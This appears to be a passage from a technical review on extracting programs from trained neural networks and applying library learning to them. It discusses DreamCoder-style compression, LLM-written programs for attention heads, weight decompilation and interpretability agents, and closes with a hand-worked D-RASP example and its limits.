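- Zhang and Chen (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, examined 138,133 public skill files. Many seemed to come from a single task or conversation, and 91.8% had at least one defect according to checks based on the official guidelines.
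- *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents often fail to load skills that would help them. Better methods of finding and refining skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test for agents, from 57.7% to 65.5%.
- In a case study, *SoK* (2026) found that skills curated by people worked better than those that agents wrote for themselves.

### Compressing past solutions or preparing for future tasks

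DreamCoder and Stitch choose functions that shorten the programs they already have. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) calls this retrospective compression and contrasts it with prospective compression, which chooses functions that should also shorten solutions to future tasks.

Both versions use the same score. For a set of functions H and a set of programs P, it is

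CU(H, P) = Σₕ |h| × occ(h, P),

where |h| is the size of function h and occ(h, P) is the number of programs that contain it, not counting cases where it appears only inside another function in H. A retrospective learner maximizes this score over the programs written so far. A prospective learner maximizes its expected value over all the programs, including those for tasks that have not arrived yet.

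Suppose the first task's solution is `Add(h, x)`, where h has 5 symbols and the whole program has 7. A retrospective learner that can save only one function saves the whole program, because it scores 7 × 1 = 7 and h scores 5 × 1 = 5. If the next three tasks use h in other ways, h's score rises to 5 × 4 = 20, while the saved program's score stays at 7. A prospective learner that expected those tasks would have saved h at the start.

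Hernandez Cano and colleagues studied which strategy people follow. Sixty participants built patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from simple shapes and operations, and they could save any intermediate pattern for later use. Half worked through 14 patterns, each of which extended an earlier one. Compressing past solutions works well here. The other half worked through 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined the same hidden part with another shape in four different ways, so recognizing that part early was useful.

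In the first experiment, the functions that people saved and those chosen by a retrospective algorithm modeled on DreamCoder both came close to the best possible compression of the full sequence. In the second, people's functions still came close, but the algorithm's did worse. GPT-5.2 did worse than people in both experiments, even when its prompt included all the earlier tasks and solutions.

The comparison has some limits. For each point in the sequence, the researchers used the functions that participants had saved most often, which removes many individual mistakes. They also ran GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting. People's choices fit prospective compression better than the alternatives the researchers tested, but they did not build a prospective learner, which would have to predict future tasks, so the results don't show how a program could make such choices.

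For mechanism extraction, the right objective depends on the library's purpose. Compressing the programs already extracted is enough to describe what they have in common. A library meant to speed up the search for programs in other networks also has to contain functions that those networks use, and past programs are a good guide to those functions only if the networks compute in similar ways.

### Learning concepts instead of functions

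A learned library can also consist of advice in plain English. Grayeli, Sehgal and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library*, tested this with LaSR, an extension of PySR, the tool used to find formulas for the arithmetic units of the Discrete Transformer. PySR keeps a population of formulas and improves them through random changes, such as replacing an operator or swapping parts of two formulas. In LaSR, a language model makes a small share of these changes, often 1%.

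In LaSR, the language model's prompt includes a few "concepts", which are sentences about what good formulas have in common. After each round, the model compares the best and worst formulas and writes a new concept. It also combines existing concepts into new ones. LaSR keeps all of them because it has no good way to score a concept.

Grayeli and colleagues tested LaSR on 100 physics equations, using slightly noisy data. PySR recovered 59 of them exactly, and LaSR recovered 67 with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Retrying the unsolved equations with more frequent calls to the language model, and finally with GPT-3.5, raised LaSR's total to 72. PySR recovered no additional equations when given the same number of retries.

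A language model may remember famous equations, so the researchers also tested LaSR on 41 unusual equations they invented. On new data from these equations, LaSR's formulas had an R² of 0.913 and PySR's had 0.070, where 1 is a perfect fit. LaSR's formulas therefore predicted the data well, but they may not be the equations that generated it.

Many of the concepts are vague, such as one that begins "The good mathematical expressions exhibit a balance between mathematical operations". Grayeli and colleagues warn that concepts may be wrong or contradict one another, and that a concept that improves the search could still mislead a scientist. Concepts also can't be expanded into code. But they affect only which formulas LaSR tries, and researchers can test the final formula without relying on them. LaSR therefore learns something like a program prior rather than new primitives, and its concepts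 can't add a function, such as sine, that the researchers left out.

LaSR also relies heavily on variable names. For instance, the name θ suggests an angle and therefore trigonometric functions. When Grayeli and colleagues hid the names, performance dropped substantially. A network's activations have no such names, so LaSR would probably help less there unless researchers had already worked out what some of the values mean.

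## Can language models write programs that reproduce parts of a trained network?

LILO and Librarian had language models write programs for tasks that people had defined. Hayes and colleagues instead had Claude write Python programs that imitate attention heads. The programs cover all 1,664 heads of four transformers, and many could replace part of a head while the network was running. However, the researchers' baselines show that many of the best-fitting programs describe heads that contribute little to the network's performance.

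### From attention maps to Python

For a text of n tokens, an attention head computes an n × n table called an attention map. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that the token at position i gives to the token at position j, so every row adds up to 1. Hayes and colleagues looked for a Python function that receives only the text and returns this table. They proceeded as follows:

1. Record the head's attention maps on texts from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories.
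2. Keep the strongest 2.5% of the attention weights and list them in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which also suggests patterns to look for, such as attention to the previous token.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 for a function that would produce these weights.
4. Run the function and compare its tables with the head's. A function that does not run scores zero.
5. Show Claude the texts on which the function did best and worst, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new texts.
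6. Compare each head with the programs written for all the heads in its model, and choose the best.

Claude wrote fewer than 4,000 candidate programs in all, for about $150. The final collection has 1,664 programs, one per head. The abstract lists fewer than 1,000 programs for three of the four models, presumably because many heads share a best program.

The score in steps 4 to 6 is called intersection over union (IoU). If Â is the program's table, then

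IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ),

where both sums run over all the entries. Take a text of two tokens and a program that always attends to the first token. The head itself divides the second token's attention between the two positions.

| Attention | Head | Program | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token to first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First token to second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
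| Second token to first | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Second token to second | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The IoU is 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67. The program automatically gets the first row right because the first token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself.

IoU is lower than s, the share of attention that the program puts in the right place. In the example, s is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. The two sums always add up to 2n, so IoU = s / (2 − s). An IoU of 0.70 therefore means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

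### How well the programs fit

The main text and the appendix of the paper report different averages. The paper does not explain the gap.

| Model | Heads | Best program (main text) | Best program (appendix) | Program written for that head (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 144 | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | – | – |

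The best programs clearly beat tables that spread attention evenly or put it on random tokens, by either set of figures. But a substantial fraction of heads still scored below 0.60. BERT, whose tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, was the hardest to fit. In one case, the program predicted a diagonal line of attention that was absent from the BERT head's actual map.

Hayes and colleagues conclude from the main-text figures that larger models are easier to describe, perhaps because each head has a narrower function. But in their appendix they describe the scores for Llama-3B as generally moderate and contrast them with the stronger matches in GPT-2, so this trend is doubtful.

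### Programs written for other heads

In step 6, only about six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama kept their own programs. For the rest (95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's), a program written for a different head fitted better. If each head had drawn its program at random from the pool, one head per model would have kept its own on average.

Near-duplicate programs explain some of this. If fifty slightly different programs attend to the first token, the best one for a particular head will usually be one that Claude wrote for another head. But near-duplicates would have similar scores, and in TinyLlama searching the pool raised the mean score from 0.28 to 0.67. The program Claude wrote from a head's own data typically described that head poorly, and most of the fit came from the search.

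The language model therefore mainly contributed a large set of plausible attention patterns, and a numerical comparison then matched patterns to heads. This resembles how Huang and colleagues matched parts of decompiled transformers against 14 primitives, except that here a language model wrote the list, which has hundreds of entries. Evidence for the program assigned to a head has to come from the match itself and from what happens when the program replaces the head, not from Claude's reasoning about the head.

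### Replacing heads with programs

Hayes and colleagues ran the networks with the programs' tables in place of some heads' attention maps, starting with the best-fitting heads. They call this an interchange intervention, although the inserted values come from a program instead of a run on another input.

They first measured perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text (a model that hesitates evenly between k possible next tokens has a perplexity of k). With a quarter of the heads replaced, average perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%. They compared this with two baselines:

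- **Wrong category.** Claude had sorted the programs into six groups, such as those that attend to the first token and those that follow syntax. Each head received a program from a group other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced.
- **Deletion.** Hayes and colleagues set the head's output to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this raised perplexity more than the programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, deletion and replacement were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

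The wrong-category baseline is easy to beat because a head that attends to the wrong tokens passes misleading information to later layers, which can be worse than passing on nothing. Deletion is a more informative baseline, and it matters most for the other main result, on question answering.

On six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and everyday reasoning, replacing up to 30–40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy as replacing them, until about half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama.

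Hayes and colleagues think the first heads to be replaced are largely attention sinks, which put nearly all their attention on the first token and contribute little to the output. A short program fits such a head very well, so the head is replaced early. A program can therefore have a high IoU with a head that does almost nothing on the texts tested.

The better evidence comes from heads where substituting a program gives a different result from deleting the head. Measured by perplexity, these include many heads in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. These heads affect the model's predictions, and the programs preserve some of that effect. Hayes and colleagues also defend describing the removable heads, since a head that makes no difference on one dataset may hold features that help predict how the model will behave on other data.

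### What a head passes on

An attention map covers only half of what a head does. The output of a head at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the information that the head reads from position j. The programs supply A, and the network goes on computing v from its own weights. Suppose that two heads always attend to the previous token, but one copies which word it is and the other copies only whether it is plural. The same program would fit both perfectly, and both would pass the replacement test.

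The programs also start from the raw text, while an attention head works on values computed by earlier layers. A program that calls a ready-made parser to find the subject of a sentence may match the head's attention without describing how the network found the subject.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes both where an attention head attends and what effect the information it copies has. Its rules were derived from the weights of GPT-2 small, not written by a language model. They connect features, which are directions in the activations that tend to stand for a recognizable kind of content, as in "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". For this rule to apply, the head must attend from "speaks" to the city, and the information it copies from there must activate the output feature for "English".

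If the city is Montreal, French is the more likely continuation. A second rule can then suppress "English", because the head attends even more strongly to "Montreal" and copies information that works against the feature. A program that reproduces the attention map could capture the attention to "Montreal" but not its negative effect. Friedman and colleagues found such suppressing rules in more than a quarter of the features in GPT-2's first layer. They point out that people who look only at texts that activate a feature will tend to miss these rules.

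These rules are less readable than a short Python function. Most features needed about 100 of them for a good description, and features in later layers needed more. The test was fairly easy because the rules only had to separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that did not activate it at all.

### Describing features in a small language

Language models have also written structured descriptions of features, in a notation much narrower than Python. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini ten texts that activated a feature and asked it for a pattern built from three primitives. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all the forms of a word, and a *field* matches anything in a category, such as colors. A pattern can put these in sequence, allow alternatives, make a part optional, or restrict a match to a context.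 For example, it can match the color in "Green Party" but not in "green apple".

A standard method described one feature in a sentence of about twenty words on the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference". The pattern for the same feature was `[:symbol 54:]`. Across 100 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, the median pattern was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 characters for descriptions from two methods that write English. The patterns were about as accurate as the English descriptions.

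Boggust and colleagues chose the primitives by hand after looking through thousands of features. They added one when it described a recurring pattern and stopped when the language covered every feature they had examined. A computer can't run most of these patterns without a language model to decide, for example, whether a word belongs to the field "political title". GPT-4o mini did this in the tests. The notation makes a description shorter and more uniform, but part of its meaning still depends on the model that interprets it.

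### Translating weights into code

Researchers can also show a language model a component's weights instead of its behavior. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate weights into programs. Such training needs many examples of weights paired with the right program, which don't exist for ordinary networks. Thurnherr and Riesen therefore generated random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them into transformers with Tracr, which gave about 533,000 pairs.

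The decompiler reads one weight matrix at a time and writes the program piece by piece. It exactly reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs. Of all its outputs, 91% compiled and 73% computed the same function as the original. One inexact output replaced the absolute value of x with "x if x > 0, otherwise 0", which was equivalent there because x was a count and could not be negative.

Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that their method is far from handling real networks. Tracr's weights are mostly zeros in a tidy arrangement, while trained weights are dense and unstructured. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the transformers it could decompile, and a person may need a few minutes to work out what even these short programs do.

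General language models can now do a similar job without special training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) started from a network that plays the video game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without any training, and all but 815 were zero. The researchers gave the weights and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra separately, and asked each to write a Python program equivalent to the network. The models could analyze the weights with code but were told not to run the network.

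Both language models finished within about six minutes, and both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The language models also described the same mechanism. Two units register the ball's direction, four compute the column where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. Programs written for three weaker networks also matched those networks in every state, including their mistakes.

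But language models had written all of these networks by planning a strategy and encoding it in a few large weights. A network trained on the same game had almost no weights equal to zero. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra to explain the weights, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but its explanation had the player collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. The layout is visible in the first layer of weights, even to a person looking at a heat map, whereas the rules depend on how the layers work together.

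Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known dataset of images in ten classes. Claude could tell from the weights of the last layer that four outputs, the vehicle classes, belonged together. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude still found the group of four but named its members from memory of the usual CIFAR-10 numbering, so it mistook the airplane output for the bird output.

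Training a model specifically to read weights may help, but so far only for tiny networks. *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to predict the output of one-layer transformers from their weights. The model succeeded only when the computation was explicitly broken down into steps.

### Describing a function by experiment

*FIND* is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that tests whether language models can work out what an unknown function does by trying inputs, forming a guess and testing it (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023). The model can run the hidden function on any inputs, and it has to describe functions of numbers or strings in code.

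Code for a string function had to give exactly the right answer on ten test inputs. For numeric functions, the error was the mean of (f(x) − g(x))² divided by the mean of f(x)², where f is the hidden function and g is the model's version, and an error below 0.1 counted as a success. GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its English descriptions of the same string functions passed 82% of the time, but that test was more lenient because another language model only had to pick, from three examples, the one that fitted the description.

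GPT-4 is outdated, so its mistakes are more instructive than its scores. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the models often described the overall behavior of a function but missed local details. In one published run, the function stays at about 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at about 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs showed the drop, with 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7. It then wrote code that places the drop between −6 and 0. The program's error works out to about 0.04, which would count as a success, because a misplaced drop makes little difference when the error is averaged over the whole range from −128 to 128. A high average IoU could hide the same kind of mistake in a program for an attention head.

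*FIND* treats functions as black boxes, but agents built in 2026 can also inspect a network's internals and intervene on them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HYVE on 84 small transformers. These were trained to follow known RASP programs, so the researchers knew what each of the 163 relevant components did. HYVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, and writes code for an experiment that could refute the proposal. If the experiment refutes it, HYVE tries again, up to three times. Its final description is in English.

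| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components placed in the right one of five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Networks whose task it described correctly | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Share of its code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The three stronger models nearly always proposed claims that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but almost half of its code failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the claim. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing step, the share of tasks Claude described correctly fell from 75% to 65%.

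Without a fixed procedure, an agent may not test its explanation. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same Claude model. It intervened on the network in 15 cases, only observed it in 12, and inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network in the other 4. Its task descriptions were correct as often as HYVE's, so a score based on the final answer would not have revealed the difference in testing.

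HYVE also did fairly well on part of an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, in which researchers had already identified ten components involved in adding three numbers. Human judges rated Claude's descriptions of eight components as correct and the other two as partly correct. Gemini got only one right, mostly because it mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a similar cycle of proposals and tests gives better explanations of single features and neurons than asking a language model once (*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, 2026).

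Letting a language model choose its own experiments does not always improve its explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain components from six published studies. The agent ran about 14 experiments and queries per component, but its explanations agreed with the published ones about as often as when the same model had a single attempt and a fixed set of results. For at least one of the studies, there were signs that Claude had memorized the published answer.

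The published answers were not always right either. One study had labeled a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, a "previous-token head". The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Hayes and colleagues' method would probably have caught the error, because a program that always attends to the previous token would have scored poorly on that head.

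## How could library learning be applied to programs extracted from networks?

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no published system that runs library learning on programs extracted from trained networks. The procedure described here is therefore a proposal that combines existing parts, and its worked example was calculated by hand.

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) come closest to applying library learning to extracted programs. They trained small networks on fourteen tasks about family relations and graphs, such as deciding whether one point in a graph leads to another in at most six steps. Their system extracts a logical formula from each network and tries to prove that it agrees with the correct formula on every possible input. If the proof succeeds, the network becomes a named function that later networks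 can use. The proof succeeded for 96 of 140 training runs, with at least one success on every task. The network for six steps combined the saved functions for two and four steps, in the opposite order from the researchers' formula.

However, Hara and Watanabe knew the correct formula for every task and specified which saved functions each network could use. They also saved whole solutions instead of looking for parts that several solutions share.

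### A possible procedure

1. Extract programs from many networks, trained on different tasks and from different random seeds. Set some of the networks aside for testing.
2. Translate the programs into a single language, and record which part of the network each step describes.
3. Run Stitch or babble on the programs to find abstractions.
4. Add the abstractions to the primitives that the extraction method tries on further networks.
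5. Extract programs from the networks set aside, test every use of an abstraction with interchange interventions, and drop the abstractions that fail.

The second step is difficult because different extraction methods can produce different code for the same operation. A MIPS program stores the previous item by copying it into a variable on each pass through a loop, while a D-RASP program looks it up by position. Stitch would find no shared structure in the two, so a first library would probably have to be built from the output of only one extraction method.

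Recording locations matters because the same function can sit in different places. The D-RASP listings already label attention steps with a layer and head, and MLP steps with a layer. Uses of the same abstraction can therefore point to layer 0 in one network and layer 2 in another, so researchers know where to intervene in each.

The tests also need a control, since disturbing almost any part of a network has some effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the effect of removing chosen components with that of removing equally many random components of the same types. A similar control for an abstraction would run the same interventions at randomly chosen locations of the same type.

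### From solving a task to matching a network

For networks, the all-or-nothing rule that DreamCoder uses for list processing would have to give way to degrees of agreement, under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. One way to write the new goal is to choose a library L, and a program π for each network N, that minimize

Σ [c × m(π, N) + DL(π | L)] + DL(L | L₀),

where the sum runs over the networks and DL is description length in bits. The number m counts the tests on which program and network disagree, and c is the cost of each disagreement in bits. A test can be an ordinary run or an interchange intervention.

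We can derive c from the number of bits needed to record the network's answers given the program's predictions. Suppose there are two possible answers and we expect the program to be wrong on 5% of tests. Recording an answer then takes log₂(1/0.95) = 0.07 bits if the program matches it and log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits if it doesn't, so c is the difference, about 4.25 bits. A correction that adds 40 bits to the program is worth making if it removes at least 10 mismatches.

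But researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like. If the correction matters for one input in 1,000, it removes about one mismatch in 1,000 tests, which is too few to justify 40 bits, but about ten in 10,000 tests, which is enough. Extra testing alone would therefore make the programs longer, until they reproduced every quirk of the network. DreamCoder avoids this problem because each of its tasks comes with a fixed set of examples.

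Requiring a minimum level of agreement may work better than penalizing each mismatch. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) treats interpretation as a constrained optimization problem, with separate measures of complexity and of faithfulness to the network. Huang and colleagues similarly choose the shortest pruned program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. Library learning would need a separate minimum for interventions, because good agreement on ordinary runs could otherwise hide poor agreement under intervention. Researchers would still have to choose both minimums.

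### A worked example

Huang and colleagues published 22 D-RASP programs from 21 networks, with two programs describing the same network at different points in its training. Two steps in the earlier program for copying numbers without repeats look like good candidates for a library. The first fetches the previous token, and the second finds a position that matches the current token and fetches what is there.

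The table shows these two functions and three others from the same programs. Capital letters are arguments. `prev` is the table that picks the previous position, and `same` is the table that matches equal values. R is a rule for special tokens such as the separator.

| Function | Definition | Symbols | Saved per use | Uses | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token fetch | `(aggregate (select pos pos prev) token)` | 6 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
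| Match-and-fetch | `(aggregate (select token K same R) V)` | 7 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Match with a second condition | `(aggregate (+ (select token K same R) S) V)` | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch by position | `(aggregate (select pos pos T) token)` | 6 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Unnamed function read out directly | `(project (mlp F X) same)` | 5 | 2 | 9 | 13 |

Under Stitch's break-even rule, the previous-token fetch is worth naming, but match-and-fetch would need a third use. Match-and-fetch appears alone in only two programs, one for copying and one for copying in reverse. The copying program matches against the stored previous tokens and fetches the token at the matching position, while the reverse program matches against the tokens and fetches the stored previous token.

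Three other programs contain the same match but add a second condition before fetching. One of them copies strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of neighboring tokens cannot, so it looks for a place where both the current and the previous token match. Stitch would treat this longer match as a different function. Stitch could name it, but it has four arguments, one more than LILO allows. Given an equation stating that adding zero to the scores changes nothing, babble could use the longer version in all five programs, saving a net 7 symbols.

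The largest saving comes from a more general function that fetches tokens by position using any table T. If a library contains this function as `at`, the previous-token fetch can be written as `(at prev)`, and naming that fetch separately saves only one more symbol. Compression would then mostly find a common way of writing attention heads, not the mechanism researchers had in mind.

The last row mostly reflects how the extraction method prints its results. When no primitive fits an MLP that feeds the output, Huang and colleagues' method combines the MLP with all the later weight tables on its path. This leaves nothing to project, so the method writes a projection that changes nothing. The nine uses share only this notation and contain different learned functions.

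The ranking is also fragile. Two of the three uses of the previous-token fetch come from the two programs for the same network. If we leave out the program from later in training, the saving for this fetch falls from 9 to 4, and the saving for fetching by position falls from 18 to 10. The notation in the last row, which saves 13, then ranks first. Once `at` is in the library, naming the previous-token fetch saves nothing.

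Even the way we translate programs into a common language affects the count, though the networks stay the same. In the table, we count a stored value once, however often the program uses it later. If we instead write out the previous-token fetch wherever a program uses its result, it appears six times instead of three, and its saving rises from 9 to 24.

These are hand counts of five candidates, and a full search might find better candidates. But the counts show that the collection is too small for the last step of the procedure. The exact previous-token fetch appears in only two networks, so setting one aside for testing leaves one network to learn from. Defining the fetch takes 6 symbols, and using it once saves only 5.

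### Do networks learn the same programs?

Library learning needs networks that share parts, and the simplest case is a group of networks trained on the same task. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of eight tasks and decompiled 56 of the 80. When distinct versions are counted within each task and then added up, the pruned networks had 32 arrangements of components, but the extracted programs had only 18 forms. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent character gave the same program, although they had seven different arrangements. A program doesn't depend on which head performs each step, so it can show a similarity that a diagram of the components would not show.

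One reason to compress programs instead of circuits (the sets of components and connections responsible for a behavior) is that a circuit is usually tied to inputs of a certain length or form. When the task is to copy a token, for example, that token could be at any position in the input, so the circuit needs a connection from each position, while the program covers them all with one line.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share a mechanism without first writing it down. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not affect the behavior. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once for each network. If a network's own variant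 is closer in s of the 2n comparisons, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks have different mechanisms, each should always be closer to its own variant, which gives s = 2n and a score of 0. If they have the same mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score near 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers from each. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

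They then compared language models on indirect object identification, which asks a model to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. A function learned from GPT-2 might therefore be useless for Pythia, even on the same task.

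A test like this could help researchers decide which networks to pool, but it does not identify the part that two networks share. To make the variants, researchers must also know which components matter for the behavior.

Different circuits can also have the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare tokens also worked.

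Repeating the extraction on the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits, so many of the differences came from the extraction itself. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers that either copied a token from the prompt or recalled one from memory, depending on a cue. The tests correctly found two mechanisms in these transformers.

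### Do different tasks share parts?

A library is more useful if its functions also apply to new tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives an encouraging example from GPT-2 Medium. The circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about the colors of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads, and interventions suggested that they followed largely the same process.

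Li and Subramani found extensive sharing across five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, but this sharing was much less informative. Removing one task's circuit lowered accuracy on another task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

Most of the shared components were whole MLPs, which contain thousands of neurons each, so two tasks can use the same MLP for different computations. The circuits Li and Subramani found at the level of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. Whole MLPs therefore seem too large a unit for finding shared functions, and single neurons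 seem too small.

Even a shared attention head may not compute the same thing in every task:

- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads that help represent the current task. For a given task, two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads on average, and the heads produced the same outputs for both. When different tasks share a head, its outputs often differ.
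- *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a shared head's role can change. It may respond to different facts, and its output may affect later components differently.
- *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) looks at the tendency of language models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common part that also worked for other relations.

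*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that components are or are not reused in a new setting. Attention heads selected on symbolic problems also had an effect on versions written in ordinary language, which suggests partial reuse. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads may help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

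Library learning should therefore use one abstraction for a head that appears in two circuits only if the abstraction predicts the effects of intervening on the head in both tasks.

Some researchers use the term "algorithmic primitives" for something less precise than a function in a program. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of the language model Phi-4 as it worked through problems such as finding a short route through several cities. They sorted the activations into 50 clusters and labeled each by the reasoning that accompanied it. For some clusters, they derived a vector that they could add to the activations to encourage the same kind of step.

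One cluster corresponded to moving to the nearest city. Adding its vector increased the share of routes built this way by up to 56%. Other vectors also had an effect, and the one for computing distances increased the share by up to 22%. Vectors also worked across tasks. The researchers took a vector for naming the last point of a path from a much simpler task and added it during route planning. Phi-4 then mentioned the last city more often, but didn't mention the first city more often. Adding two vectors could combine two operations in Llama-3-8B, but this failed in some other models.

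These results suggest that language models reuse steps across tasks, but a vector has no definition that researchers could unfold and check. Lippl and colleagues also note that the size of a primitive depends partly on choices such as the number of clusters, and that some of their primitives may consist of smaller ones. Researchers could use a vector to decide where to look for a shared function, but they would still have to extract the function.

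### What could go wrong

The most immediate problem is that there are too few programs. In the D-RASP collection, the exact previous-token fetch appears in about one network in ten. If other useful functions are equally rare, finding three uses to learn from and three more for testing would take about 60 networks. Training on the same tasks with more random seeds would add networks, but it could also fill the library with whole solutions to the tasks that have the most copies.

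The largest existing collection of extracted programs is probably Hayes and colleagues' set of 1,664 Python programs for attention heads. But Claude wrote all the candidate programs, so repeated fragments may reflect its programming habits. Many of the programs are also near-duplicates.

Extraction methods leave their own patterns in the programs they produce, like the empty projections in the worked example. Li and Subramani measured such effects in circuits. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits found by the same method for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits found by two different methods for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuits more than the task did.

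Repeating the extraction can remove some of the noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This would not remove patterns that a method produces every time, so researchers would also need to compare programs from different methods. The D-RASP programs seem fairly stable across pruning runs. For 10 of 21 networks, every sufficiently accurate run gave the same program.

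Approximate programs carry a further risk, because a library can store a function with a small error and reuse it in other programs. The network for copying in reverse shows how a function can look right and still be wrong. Given 14, 23, 6, 9, the network should write 9, 6, 23, 14. After writing 9 and 6, it looks for other places where 6 occurs and fetches the token before it. In the input, that token is 23, which is correct. But the 6 it has just written comes after a 9, so a function that used this 6 would fetch the wrong token.

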